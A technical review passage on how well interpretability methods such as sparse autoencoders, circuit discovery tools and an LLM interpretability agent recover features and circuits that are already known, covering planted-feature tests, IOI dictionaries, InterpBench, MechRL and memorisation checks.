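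The results on Qwen3-8B-Base only partly fit the argument. Zhuo and colleagues found that early layers received more latents than their low reconstruction error would suggest, with 13.8 per token in layer 3 compared with an average of 10, and they connect this to the ease of writing to later layers. The last layer received fewer than one latent per token, since earlier latents did much of its computation. But the middle layers received the largest share, with a peak in layer 16, so the computation did not collapse into the first layers as it had in the toy network. Counting active latents cannot show whether any of them skip a step. To test that, researchers would have to break the connection between two layers in the original model and see whether the behaviour survives. They could do this in the toy network because they knew which connection to break.

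## Can the methods recover features that are already known?

Researchers could tell that the cross-layer transcoder took a shortcut because they had built the toy network themselves and knew its real steps. The same approach can test whether SAE latents match features, but only if the right answer is already known. That answer becomes less certain as the setting becomes more realistic. In synthetic data, researchers choose the features and know them exactly. In GPT-2 small, they can use the published IOI circuit to work out what information the activations should carry. In larger models, they usually have only a list of concepts that people find natural, and the model may not represent those concepts as single directions.

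### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from features of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th true feature, a vector of length 1. $b_i$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't, and $c_i$ is a random strength, typically close to 1. On average, 20 features were active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the true number of features and the average number active. Earlier synthetic tests had typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the problem easier than the one real SAEs face.

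Korznikov and colleagues compared four types of SAE. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they trained BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one, and Matryoshka, which arranges its latents in a hierarchy. They scored each true feature by its closest latent:

$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, d_j\rangle}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert},$$

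where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. This is the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any latent, and it equals 1 when a latent points in exactly the right direction. Low scores mean little, because in 100 dimensions the best match among 3,200 random directions would already have a cosine of about a third.

In the first setting, every feature was equally common. Three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good, but they found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input makes it harder for training to find another way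 to reconstruct the activations. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three types failed because of how they learn.

The second setting gave the features very unequal frequencies, as researchers see in real SAEs. The most common appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore ignore the rest with little increase in its reconstruction error, which makes it harder to discover a mechanism that depends on a rare feature.

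Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated. Its recovery score is each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, averaged over all true features. The benchmark columns below show results for a target of 20 active latents.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | SynthSAEBench, average best cosine | SynthSAEBench, variance explained |
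|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 | 90% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 | 84% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.32 | 80% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 | 77% |

When BatchTopK could use 100 latents at a time, it explained 89% of the variance, almost as much as TopK did with 20, but its average best cosine was still only 0.49. So two SAEs can reconstruct the same data about equally well but find quite different numbers of features.

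Korznikov and colleagues advise against concluding from this result that researchers should simply use TopK. They call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data because, on a real model's activations, TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well as trained ones on the usual benchmarks. But they argue in the same paper that those benchmarks don't distinguish good sets of latents from bad ones. The near tie therefore doesn't rule out that TopK finds more real features than the others, and whether it does is still an open question.

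The features in the main experiment were active independently of one another. Features in real text are not, and this adds a problem that a small example can show. Suppose that two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, point at right angles to each other and always occur together with equal strength $a$. Every activation is then $a(f_1 + f_2)$. A single latent with the direction

$$d = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

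and the value $\sqrt{2}\,a$ rebuilds this exactly. Its cosine with each feature, though, is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so by a cut-off of 0.8 the SAE has explained all of the variance and recovered neither feature. Training also prefers this solution. It uses one active latent instead of two, and under the standard penalty on absolute values it costs $\sqrt{2}\,a$ instead of $2a$.

If two features always occur together in the data, no amount of that data would reveal that a method had merged them. To separate them, a researcher would need an input on which one occurs without the other. The merger matters only if later layers sometimes treat the two features differently. Korznikov and colleagues expect that correlations between features would only make their test harder, and correlations of this kind certainly would.

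### Supervised dictionaries for IOI

Moving to a real model means giving up certainty about the features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, got as close to an answer key as they could by using the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit depends on three attributes of a prompt: the name it should output (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of them comes first (Pos). Makelov and colleagues built one feature for each value of each attribute, such as "IO is Mary", and approximated the activation on a prompt $p$ as

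$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over all prompts. To obtain the feature for "IO is Mary" at some attention head, they averaged that head's activation over all prompts whose answer is Mary and subtracted $\bar{a}$. The repeated names and the word order vary independently of the answer in these prompts, so their effects average out. For tasks in which the attributes are correlated, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the features by least-squares regression instead.

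They call the resulting set a *supervised dictionary* because it relies on labels that people supply. They tested it before using it to judge SAEs. If the features are right, subtracting "IO is Mary" from an activation and adding "IO is Alice" should have the same effect as patching in the activation from a matching prompt about Alice. After this edit, the model's prediction matched the one from real patching in more than 80% of cases. The test is less informative for the repeated name, because changing that name often doesn't affect the prediction.

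Makelov and colleagues then trained two groups of SAEs at the same places in the circuit, one on IOI sentences only and the other on ordinary web text. They compared both groups with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

The reconstruction test replaced the activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference survived. A reverse test removed the reconstructed part and kept the remainder. The SAEs trained on IOI sentences did clearly, but not disastrously, worse than the supervised dictionary, and those trained on web text did worse still.

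*Control.* The experimenters wanted to change one attribute by editing a few latents, without assuming that any latent stands for that attribute. They took each prompt's activation $a_s$ and the activation $a_t$ from a prompt that differs only in the attribute. They searched for at most $k$ latents to remove from $a_s$ or copy from $a_t$, so that the edited activation came as close as possible to $a_t$. The chosen latents could differ from prompt to prompt, so the test didn't penalise an SAE for dividing the names among its latents in an unexpected way.

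Even so, the SAEs gave poor control over the task. Editing up to six latents in the SAEs trained on IOI sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer. With the supervised dictionary, removing one feature and adding another was enough. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more edits for a noticeable effect, and that many edits often removed nearly everything in the reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues also trained the encoders of some SAEs on IOI sentences while keeping the decoder directions fixed at random. These SAEs did much worse than the normal ones trained on IOI sentences, but about as well as those trained on web text.

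The SAEs did better on interpretability. Makelov and colleagues scored possible descriptions of each latent with the $F_1$ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a latent is active on 100 prompts, 60 of which have the answer Mary, its precision for "IO is Mary" is 0.6. If 80 prompts in all have that answer, its recall is 60/80, or 0.75, and its $F_1$ score is 0.67. Many latents scored highly for some name or position, even in the SAEs trained on web text, and the descriptions fitted the roles that Wang and colleagues had given to the heads. In the SAEs trained on IOI sentences, keeping the latents with scores of at least 0.6 preserved much of the performance, and removing them destroyed much of it.

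So a person reading these latents would get a roughly correct idea of what each head does, although editing the latents gave poor control. A readable label is evidence that the information is present, but it does not show that the latent captures all of it or separates it from other information.

Two of the errors that Makelov and colleagues found matter for discovery. The first, which they call *feature occlusion*, appeared in one of the name mover heads, in the vector that determines where the head attends. The vector carries both the answer name and the repeated name, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found latents for many of the answer names but few of the repeated ones, because the supervised features for the answer names were slightly larger. When the researchers artificially shrank those features, latents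 for the repeated names began to appear.

The second error is *over-splitting*. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and other training data, so overfitting alone could not explain them. Makelov and colleagues then built a toy dataset with two clusters of activations. They found that, even with unlimited data, an SAE with many latents could reach a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster, so more data would not fix over-splitting in such a case.

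People chose the attributes in the supervised dictionary, and Makelov and colleagues accept that a different set might fit the model just as well. They studied one task in one small model and did not tune their SAEs exhaustively.

### SAGE: the same test in more models

The method was laborious to extend because it needed a known circuit and a separate SAE at every location in that circuit. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) removed both requirements.

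To find where a model uses an attribute, Venhoff and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads affects the logit difference. They kept the connections with the largest average effect over 250 pairs, checked them by ablation, and built supervised features at those points, with a fitted weight for each feature. Public sparse autoencoders are usually trained on the residual stream, not on the output of each head. Since a head's output is one of the terms that add up to the residual stream, they took the latents active on the residual stream, kept those that pointed in a similar direction to the head's output, and fitted new coefficients to rebuild that output.

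On IOI in GPT-2 small, the results were much the same as before. The supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for reconstruction and made over 90% of edits correctly. Two public SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse, and at the points that mattered for the repeated name or the word order, even 16 edits barely changed the model's predictions. The one difference was that editing the repeated name at some points made the model predict a generic word such as "the", perhaps because the edit weakened the signal against the repeated name instead of replacing it.

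The second task was induction, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, which is much larger than GPT-2 small, the supervised dictionary made more than 80% of edits correctly. The SAEs reached 40–50% with 16 edits. With two edits, an SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded 25% of the time and one with 16,000 succeeded about 5% of the time. The larger SAE therefore seems to come closer to representing each name with a few latents.

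These comparisons put SAEs at a disadvantage because they were not trained on the outputs of individual heads, so part of the shortfall may come from how Venhoff and colleagues adapted them. Choosing the test points by gradient estimates also means that the supervised dictionary is used where the attribute is known to have a large effect. Still, the supervised features show that a few directions are enough to control these attributes, and the SAEs did not isolate those directions.

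### Labelled concepts

For most behaviours, researchers have no known circuit that shows which features an SAE should recover. They can still choose a concept, collect texts with and without it, and test whether SAE latents help to detect or produce it. This tells them less about the model's features than a known circuit would, because when an SAE does badly, its latents may be wrong or the model may not represent the concept as a single feature.

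Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used *probing*, which means training a small classifier to predict the label from a model's activations. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For each SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression on only the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average value differed most between the two classes. The baselines, trained directly on the activations, were logistic regression with and without a reduction to principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

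If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best test score, some will beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each task and then measured it on the test set. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added. They scored methods by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one.

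With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This is not very surprising, because an SAE discards some of the information in the activations, so a classifier with enough examples should do at least as well on the original activations. SAEs have a better chance when examples are few, because if latents match concepts, the classifier doesn't have to learn the right direction from scratch. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

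They also tested eight tasks on data unlike the training data, such as sentences translated into another language. Latents that capture the meaning of a concept should still work on such data, but the SAE probes generally did worse than plain logistic regression. The eight latents in the probe for the phrase "living room" included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of the eight raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024, so the irrelevant latents were only a small part of the problem.

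Other studies have reported better results from SAE classifiers, often after combining latents from every token in a text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, attributes part of the disagreement to the baselines. In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, the apparent advantage of these pooled SAE probes shrank once the baseline could also combine activations from all tokens, with learned weights. The survey cautions that pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents. Settling the matter requires varying one of these factors at a time on the same model and data.

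*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and *steering*, which means changing a model's activations so that a concept appears in its output. It took 500 concepts for each task from the latent descriptions that accompany Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept and, for the detection test, difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

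A simple competitor is the *difference in means*. The experimenter averages the activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

The sets $H^+$ and $H^-$ hold the activations from the two kinds of text. To detect the concept, the experimenter takes the dot product of $w$ with a new activation. To steer the model, they add a multiple of $w$ to its activations. Makelov and colleagues used almost the same calculation for names in IOI. Wu and colleagues needed only 144 labelled examples per concept.

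For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that repeated the concept endlessly but ignored the question scored zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the difference in means was among the best methods. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

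Every concept began as a description of an SAE latent, which should have helped the SAEs. But an automatic process wrote those descriptions, and a latent may score badly because its description is wrong and the test is for a concept it never represented.

Newer work is more favourable to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B with concepts from several Stack Exchange forums and reports, contrary to Wu and colleagues, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Peng and colleagues cite other positive results on known concepts, including work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who argue that SAEs work well for steering when the right features are selected. If so, part of the earlier failure came from how researchers chose the latents, and the 2025 comparisons are not conclusive.

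### Does failure on known concepts matter for discovery?

Peng and colleagues report that the negative results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to announce that it would give SAE research a lower priority. They argue that these results concern only work on known concepts, not the discovery of unknown ones.

An "unknown" concept here is one that the researcher cannot specify in advance as the answer to the question. For example, a researcher studying news headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

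Peng and colleagues' main positive case is generating hypotheses about text. Movva and co-authors trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as headlines, selected the latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods such as topic models, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. The other main case is the work of Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which includes the rhyming poems and an addition problem. For 36 + 59, they found latents for a final digit of 5 and for sums of roughly 40 and 50, which together lead to 95. Peng and colleagues also mention an SAE analysis showing that a larger version of OLMo 2 was better than a smaller one at archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for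 "would", which researchers probably wouldn't have thought to test.

The baselines that beat SAEs at probing can't make such discoveries, because the difference in means needs labelled examples of a concept. Peng and colleagues add that a discovery tool can be useful even if it is unreliable. Once it has suggested that surprise predicts clicks, researchers can label the headlines for surprise directly and check the correlation without the SAE. If the latent missed half of the surprising headlines, this check will reveal the problem. A monitor that relies on the same latent has no later check to catch its errors.

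A bad classifier can produce leads that nobody would otherwise have had. But the argument depends heavily on the later check, which is stronger for headlines than for mechanisms inside a language model. For headlines, both the outcome and the texts that people label exist independently of the SAE. For a mechanism, Peng and colleagues suggest checking whether a supposed addition latent is active during addition. That would expose a bad label, but a latent can be active during addition without contributing to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene on the model to test for that kind of contribution.

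The argument also doesn't show how often the unfamiliar findings are wrong, which matters even if they are tested afterwards. Suppose an SAE produces 1,000 candidate explanations, and a test passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. If half of the candidates are correct, 450 correct and 50 incorrect explanations pass, so one in ten of those that pass is wrong. If only 5% are correct, 45 correct and 95 incorrect explanations pass, so about two thirds of those that pass are wrong. Peng and colleagues give examples of successful discoveries but don't estimate what share of candidates are correct before testing, and that share can't be estimated from successes alone.

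Their distinction explains why an SAE might lose to a classifier that learned from labelled examples, but it doesn't explain the results with planted features. Those SAEs learned from unlabelled data, so the test measured whether they could discover features that the researchers already knew were there. Most of them missed over 90% of the features when frequencies were realistic. One can object that the data were artificial and had far less structure than language. Makelov and colleagues' work on supervised IOI dictionaries partly answers this objection, because they also trained their SAEs without labels, but on real activations.

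Checking the features an SAE suggests does not reveal the ones it misses. A researcher who trusted the latents for the name mover head would have concluded that the head attends based on the answer name and makes little use of the repeated one. That conclusion would have been false even if each latent behind it had passed its own test.

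## Can the methods recover circuits that are already known?

A circuit specifies which components pass information to which others, so a list of correct features is not enough to describe one. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, but that score depends on how they ablate the rest of the model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. If the right circuit is known in advance, researchers can compare it directly with the circuit a method finds. They can build a known circuit into a model themselves or rely on one that others have published.

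### Circuits built into a model

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to read and averages their values, as an attention head does.

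Tracr's main example is a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first sets a variable called `is_x` to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere, then averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions. To compile it, Tracr finds each variable's possible values, turns each operation into an MLP or attention block, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and then writes the weight matrices. The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for the answer. One MLP layer computes `is_x`, one attention head computes the average, and the remaining layers do nothing.

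A compiled model is much tidier than a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a compiled head either selects a position or ignores it, whereas trained heads usually spread their attention. A method that does well on compiled models could therefore still fail on trained ones.

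InterpBench is an attempt to keep the known circuit but make the weights more realistic. Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to carry out the computation of a compiled model, after deciding which component of the new network should do the work of which component in the old one. Their training method builds on *interchange interventions*, which are a form of activation patching. They take a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, run both models on $b$, and replace one variable with its value from $s$. The two models should then give the same output:

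$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H,b,s,V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\big).$$

Here $M^H$ is the compiled model, $M^L$ is the network in training, $V^H$ is a variable in $M^H$, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the component of $M^L$ assigned to it. In the example above, suppose the base input is "aa" and the source input is "xa". The base output is 0, 0. With `is_x` copied from the source, the compiled model outputs 1, 1/2. The network in training must produce the same output when the experimenter copies the activation of the MLP assigned to `is_x` from the source run.

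This loss never touches the components outside the intended circuit, so they remain free to do part of the work. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks on it alone, some of those components did have large effects on the output. They therefore added a *strictness loss*,

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,V^L)\big),$$

where $V^L$ is a component outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. It penalises the network if patching such a component changes the answer. They trained the main models until both kinds of intervention gave the right result every time on validation data.

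InterpBench contains 86 models. Eighty-five carry out compiled programs such as counting and sorting, and one carries out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. On 11 randomly selected tasks, Gupta and colleagues ablated the components that a discovery method had rejected and compared the loss of accuracy in InterpBench models, models compiled directly from the programs, and ordinarily trained networks. The InterpBench models resembled the ordinary networks more closely than the directly compiled models did.

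### Scoring a recovered circuit

With a known circuit, every connection in the model is either inside or outside it, so a discovery method can make two kinds of error. It can miss an edge that belongs to the circuit (a false negative) or include one that doesn't (a false positive). The standard summary uses two rates:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

The true positive rate is the share of real circuit edges that the method finds. The false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. Most methods give each edge a score and keep those above a threshold, so a lower threshold raises both rates. The AUC, which the previous section used for classifiers, summarises both rates over all thresholds.

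A low false positive rate can be misleading because circuits are small compared with the whole model. Suppose a model has 32,000 edges, roughly the number in GPT-2 small, and 200 of them form the true circuit. A method that finds 180 of these has a true positive rate of 90%. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly accepts 318 of the other 31,800 edges, so almost two thirds of the edges it returns are wrong.

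Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 of their models. One was ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which ablates edges one after another and removes those that barely affect the output. It clearly beat a version of *subnetwork probing*, which trains a mask over the model's components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison of the two methods was much less conclusive. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients at several points (EAP-IG) was competitive with ACDC.

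These results come from tiny networks that each perform a single task, and Gupta and colleagues say that their models have too few features to show superposition. The strictness loss also applies only to inputs from the task. Still, circuits in trained models may resemble the built-in ones to some degree. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a short part of each program that was enough for the task. They often found simple programs in models that generalized to inputs longer than those in training.

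Even a built-in circuit can have more than one correct description. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the original program from compiled weights. It reproduced the program exactly in over 30% of cases and gave a program that computes the same function in over 70%. Counting every difference from the original as an error would therefore be too strict, but comparing only outputs would be too lenient a test of mechanism, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different steps.

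### Published circuits as the answer key

Researchers can test a method on a model whose circuits nobody designed by using circuits that earlier studies worked out by hand. O'Neill and Bui (2024) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* for three tasks: IOI, *greater-than* (continuing a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32), and predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

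For each task they wrote positive examples, which have a correct answer, and similar negative examples, which don't. They trained an SAE on the outputs of all the attention heads, using only ten examples, and recorded the most active latent for each head and example as its "code". If $p_i$ is the set of codes that head $i$ produces on positive examples and $n_i$ the set on negative ones, the head's score is

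$$u_i = \frac{|p_i \setminus n_i|}{|p_i \cup n_i|}.$$

A head that uses six codes in all, three of them only on positive examples, scores 0.5. The method includes heads with high scores in the circuit. A second version scores pairs of heads by the codes that occur together.

The method had a higher AUC than ACDC and two other methods, except on edges for the Python task, where ACDC did better. It also found the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which other automatic methods had struggled to find. It usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small.

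Two features of this test make it easier than finding a new circuit. First, AUC covers every threshold, but a researcher without a known circuit to check against has to choose one. O'Neill and Bui found that about the same threshold was best for IOI and greater-than, which is encouraging but covers only two tasks. Second, they already knew what the circuits did when they wrote the negative examples. For IOI, they used sentences with three different names, as Wang and colleagues had, which removes exactly the information the published circuit uses. For an unfamiliar behaviour, nobody would know which change to make to the examples.

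A published circuit may also be incomplete, so an apparent false positive can be a correct discovery. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer out of the IOI circuit, although ablating the first MLP layer had a large effect on the task. If a method included that layer, scoring it against their circuit would count the layer as a false positive.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, combined recovery with two other checks. A reinforcement learning agent started from a set of edges in GPT-2 small and learned to remove as many as possible without losing faithfulness. It trained on variants of the same three behaviours and then, with its parameters fixed, searched for circuits for seven others. Khadka's checks were:

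- *Ground-truth recovery.* Earlier studies had named specific components for six of the seven new behaviours, and the circuits contained 42 of these 44. They had all seven for choosing a pronoun to match a name, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement, and seven of eight for completing acronyms.
- *Necessity.* Ablating the circuit's edges from the full model should destroy the behaviour. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 is the score with every edge removed.
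- *Specificity.* A random circuit with the same number of edges should not work, and these scored 0.00 on every behaviour.

The recovery figures are less impressive given the size of the circuits. The pronoun circuit had 628 edges in a graph with 158 nodes, or about four per node. If a component counts as recovered when the circuit includes just one of its edges, a circuit that large can include most of the components on any list. The recovery figure would be more informative if compared with the number of listed components that random circuits of the same size contain. ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.94 on this behaviour with only 67 edges, so many of the 628 are unnecessary for a circuit of reasonable quality. The specificity check is also easy to pass, because random edges are unlikely to form complete paths from input to output.

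Khadka reports another limit. Because the full graph was too large to search, EAP-IG first reduced it to 3,000 edges. Induction, one of the best-studied behaviours in the field, needed about 16,000 edges before a faithful circuit could be found, so Khadka excluded it. A success rate calculated from the remaining behaviours therefore leaves out a known case that the method couldn't handle.

These tests measure *sensitivity*, the share of known mechanisms that a method can find. Circuits that people have worked out by hand probably have a clearer structure than most, so sensitivity may be lower for other circuits. The tests don't measure how often a proposed circuit for an unfamiliar behaviour is wrong. To estimate that, researchers would need a set of such proposals and an independent way to check which are correct.

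### An agent that explains published circuits

After researchers find the components of a circuit, they still have the harder task of explaining what each one does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave this task to Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, and compared its explanations with those of human researchers.

The test used six published analyses. Two covered indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M. The others covered greater-than, acronyms, naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier, and *entity tracking*, where a model reads which object is in which box and must then complete "Box F contains the". The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 attention heads. The agent received the list of components in each published circuit, so it was tested only on explaining them.

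For each component, the agent started from 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. It could inspect where a head attended, patch activations between prompts, or use the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into token probabilities. In every round it studied the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments, often with prompts of its own. It made about 14 tool calls per component on average. Claude then grouped the components by function. To score the explanations, a second language model, GPT-5, tried to match each one to a description in the original study. A separate score measured how closely the groups matched the published ones.

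Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler, *one-shot* system, which gave Claude a fixed set of measurements and asked for an explanation without letting it run further experiments. The agent and the one-shot system performed about equally well. Both looked competitive with the human researchers, although neither matched them consistently.

The agent's investigations were more thorough than its scores indicate. For example, when it studied one of the IOI name mover heads, it tested whether the head also responded to verbs other than "gave" and to companies instead of people. This work didn't count toward the score, which was based only on the final explanation. But because the two systems tied, it is also unclear how much either system's answers depended on experiments, if at all.

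### Remembering the answer

Claude's training data may have included the published studies. To check, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. It named the 2022 paper, listed the main classes of heads and gave their positions in the model. It made some errors, such as adding two heads to the three published duplicate token heads.

The signs of memory were easy to miss during the main experiment. Claude never said that it recognised the IOI task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. It also made mistakes, even though it had a largely correct answer available. Wrong answers and new wording are therefore poor evidence that an agent worked something out for itself.

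Besides remembering a known circuit, a model can take a shortcut by guessing it from the task. When the researchers asked Claude about the entity tracking circuit, it said that it didn't know of one. It then guessed steps that broadly matched the published account: connect each object to its box, find the box in the question, and copy the object to the output. The task itself suggests much of what these steps describe.

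Haklay and colleagues then tried to separate memory from reasoning by corrupting the agent's evidence. They shuffled each set of experimental results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

Both systems did much worse on IOI once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. Claude's score should have stayed the same at every value of $\alpha$ if it had relied only on memory, so the drop shows that the systems were using the results. Their scores hardly changed at lower values, which is harder to interpret. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have detected the real pattern through the noise, since the original pattern repeats across prompts and shuffled values may not.

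### When the published answer is in doubt

Some disagreements between Claude and the human researchers pointed to problems in the published accounts. The earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M had labelled head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6) a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. Claude's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text dataset. They found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

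This makes the label incomplete, but it doesn't refute the original account of IOI, because a head might reliably attend to the previous token in IOI sentences and do something else in other text. If the label is used as an answer key, however, an agent that accurately described the head's mixed behaviour could lose points for disagreeing with it.

The entity tracking study raised a similar doubt about 40 heads it had described as "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. In a test on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object less than half the time. One head did so in 90% of cases and another in 2%. Attention alone can't establish what a head contributes, but with this much variation, one description is unlikely to fit all 40 equally well.

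### Testing groups by exchanging their members

Since the published explanations can be wrong or already in an agent's memory, Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't use them. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. For each pair of heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, they exchanged the matrices that determine where the heads attend (KQ), and separately those that determine what they copy (OV). They defined the distance between the heads as

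$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the model's probabilities for the next token. Identical probabilities give 0.

They then scored each grouping of heads with the *silhouette score*. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

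$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, this gives about 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average scores for five of the circuits. Its last column gives the rank correlation between this score and how well Claude's groups agreed with the published ones.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot | Correlation |
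|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

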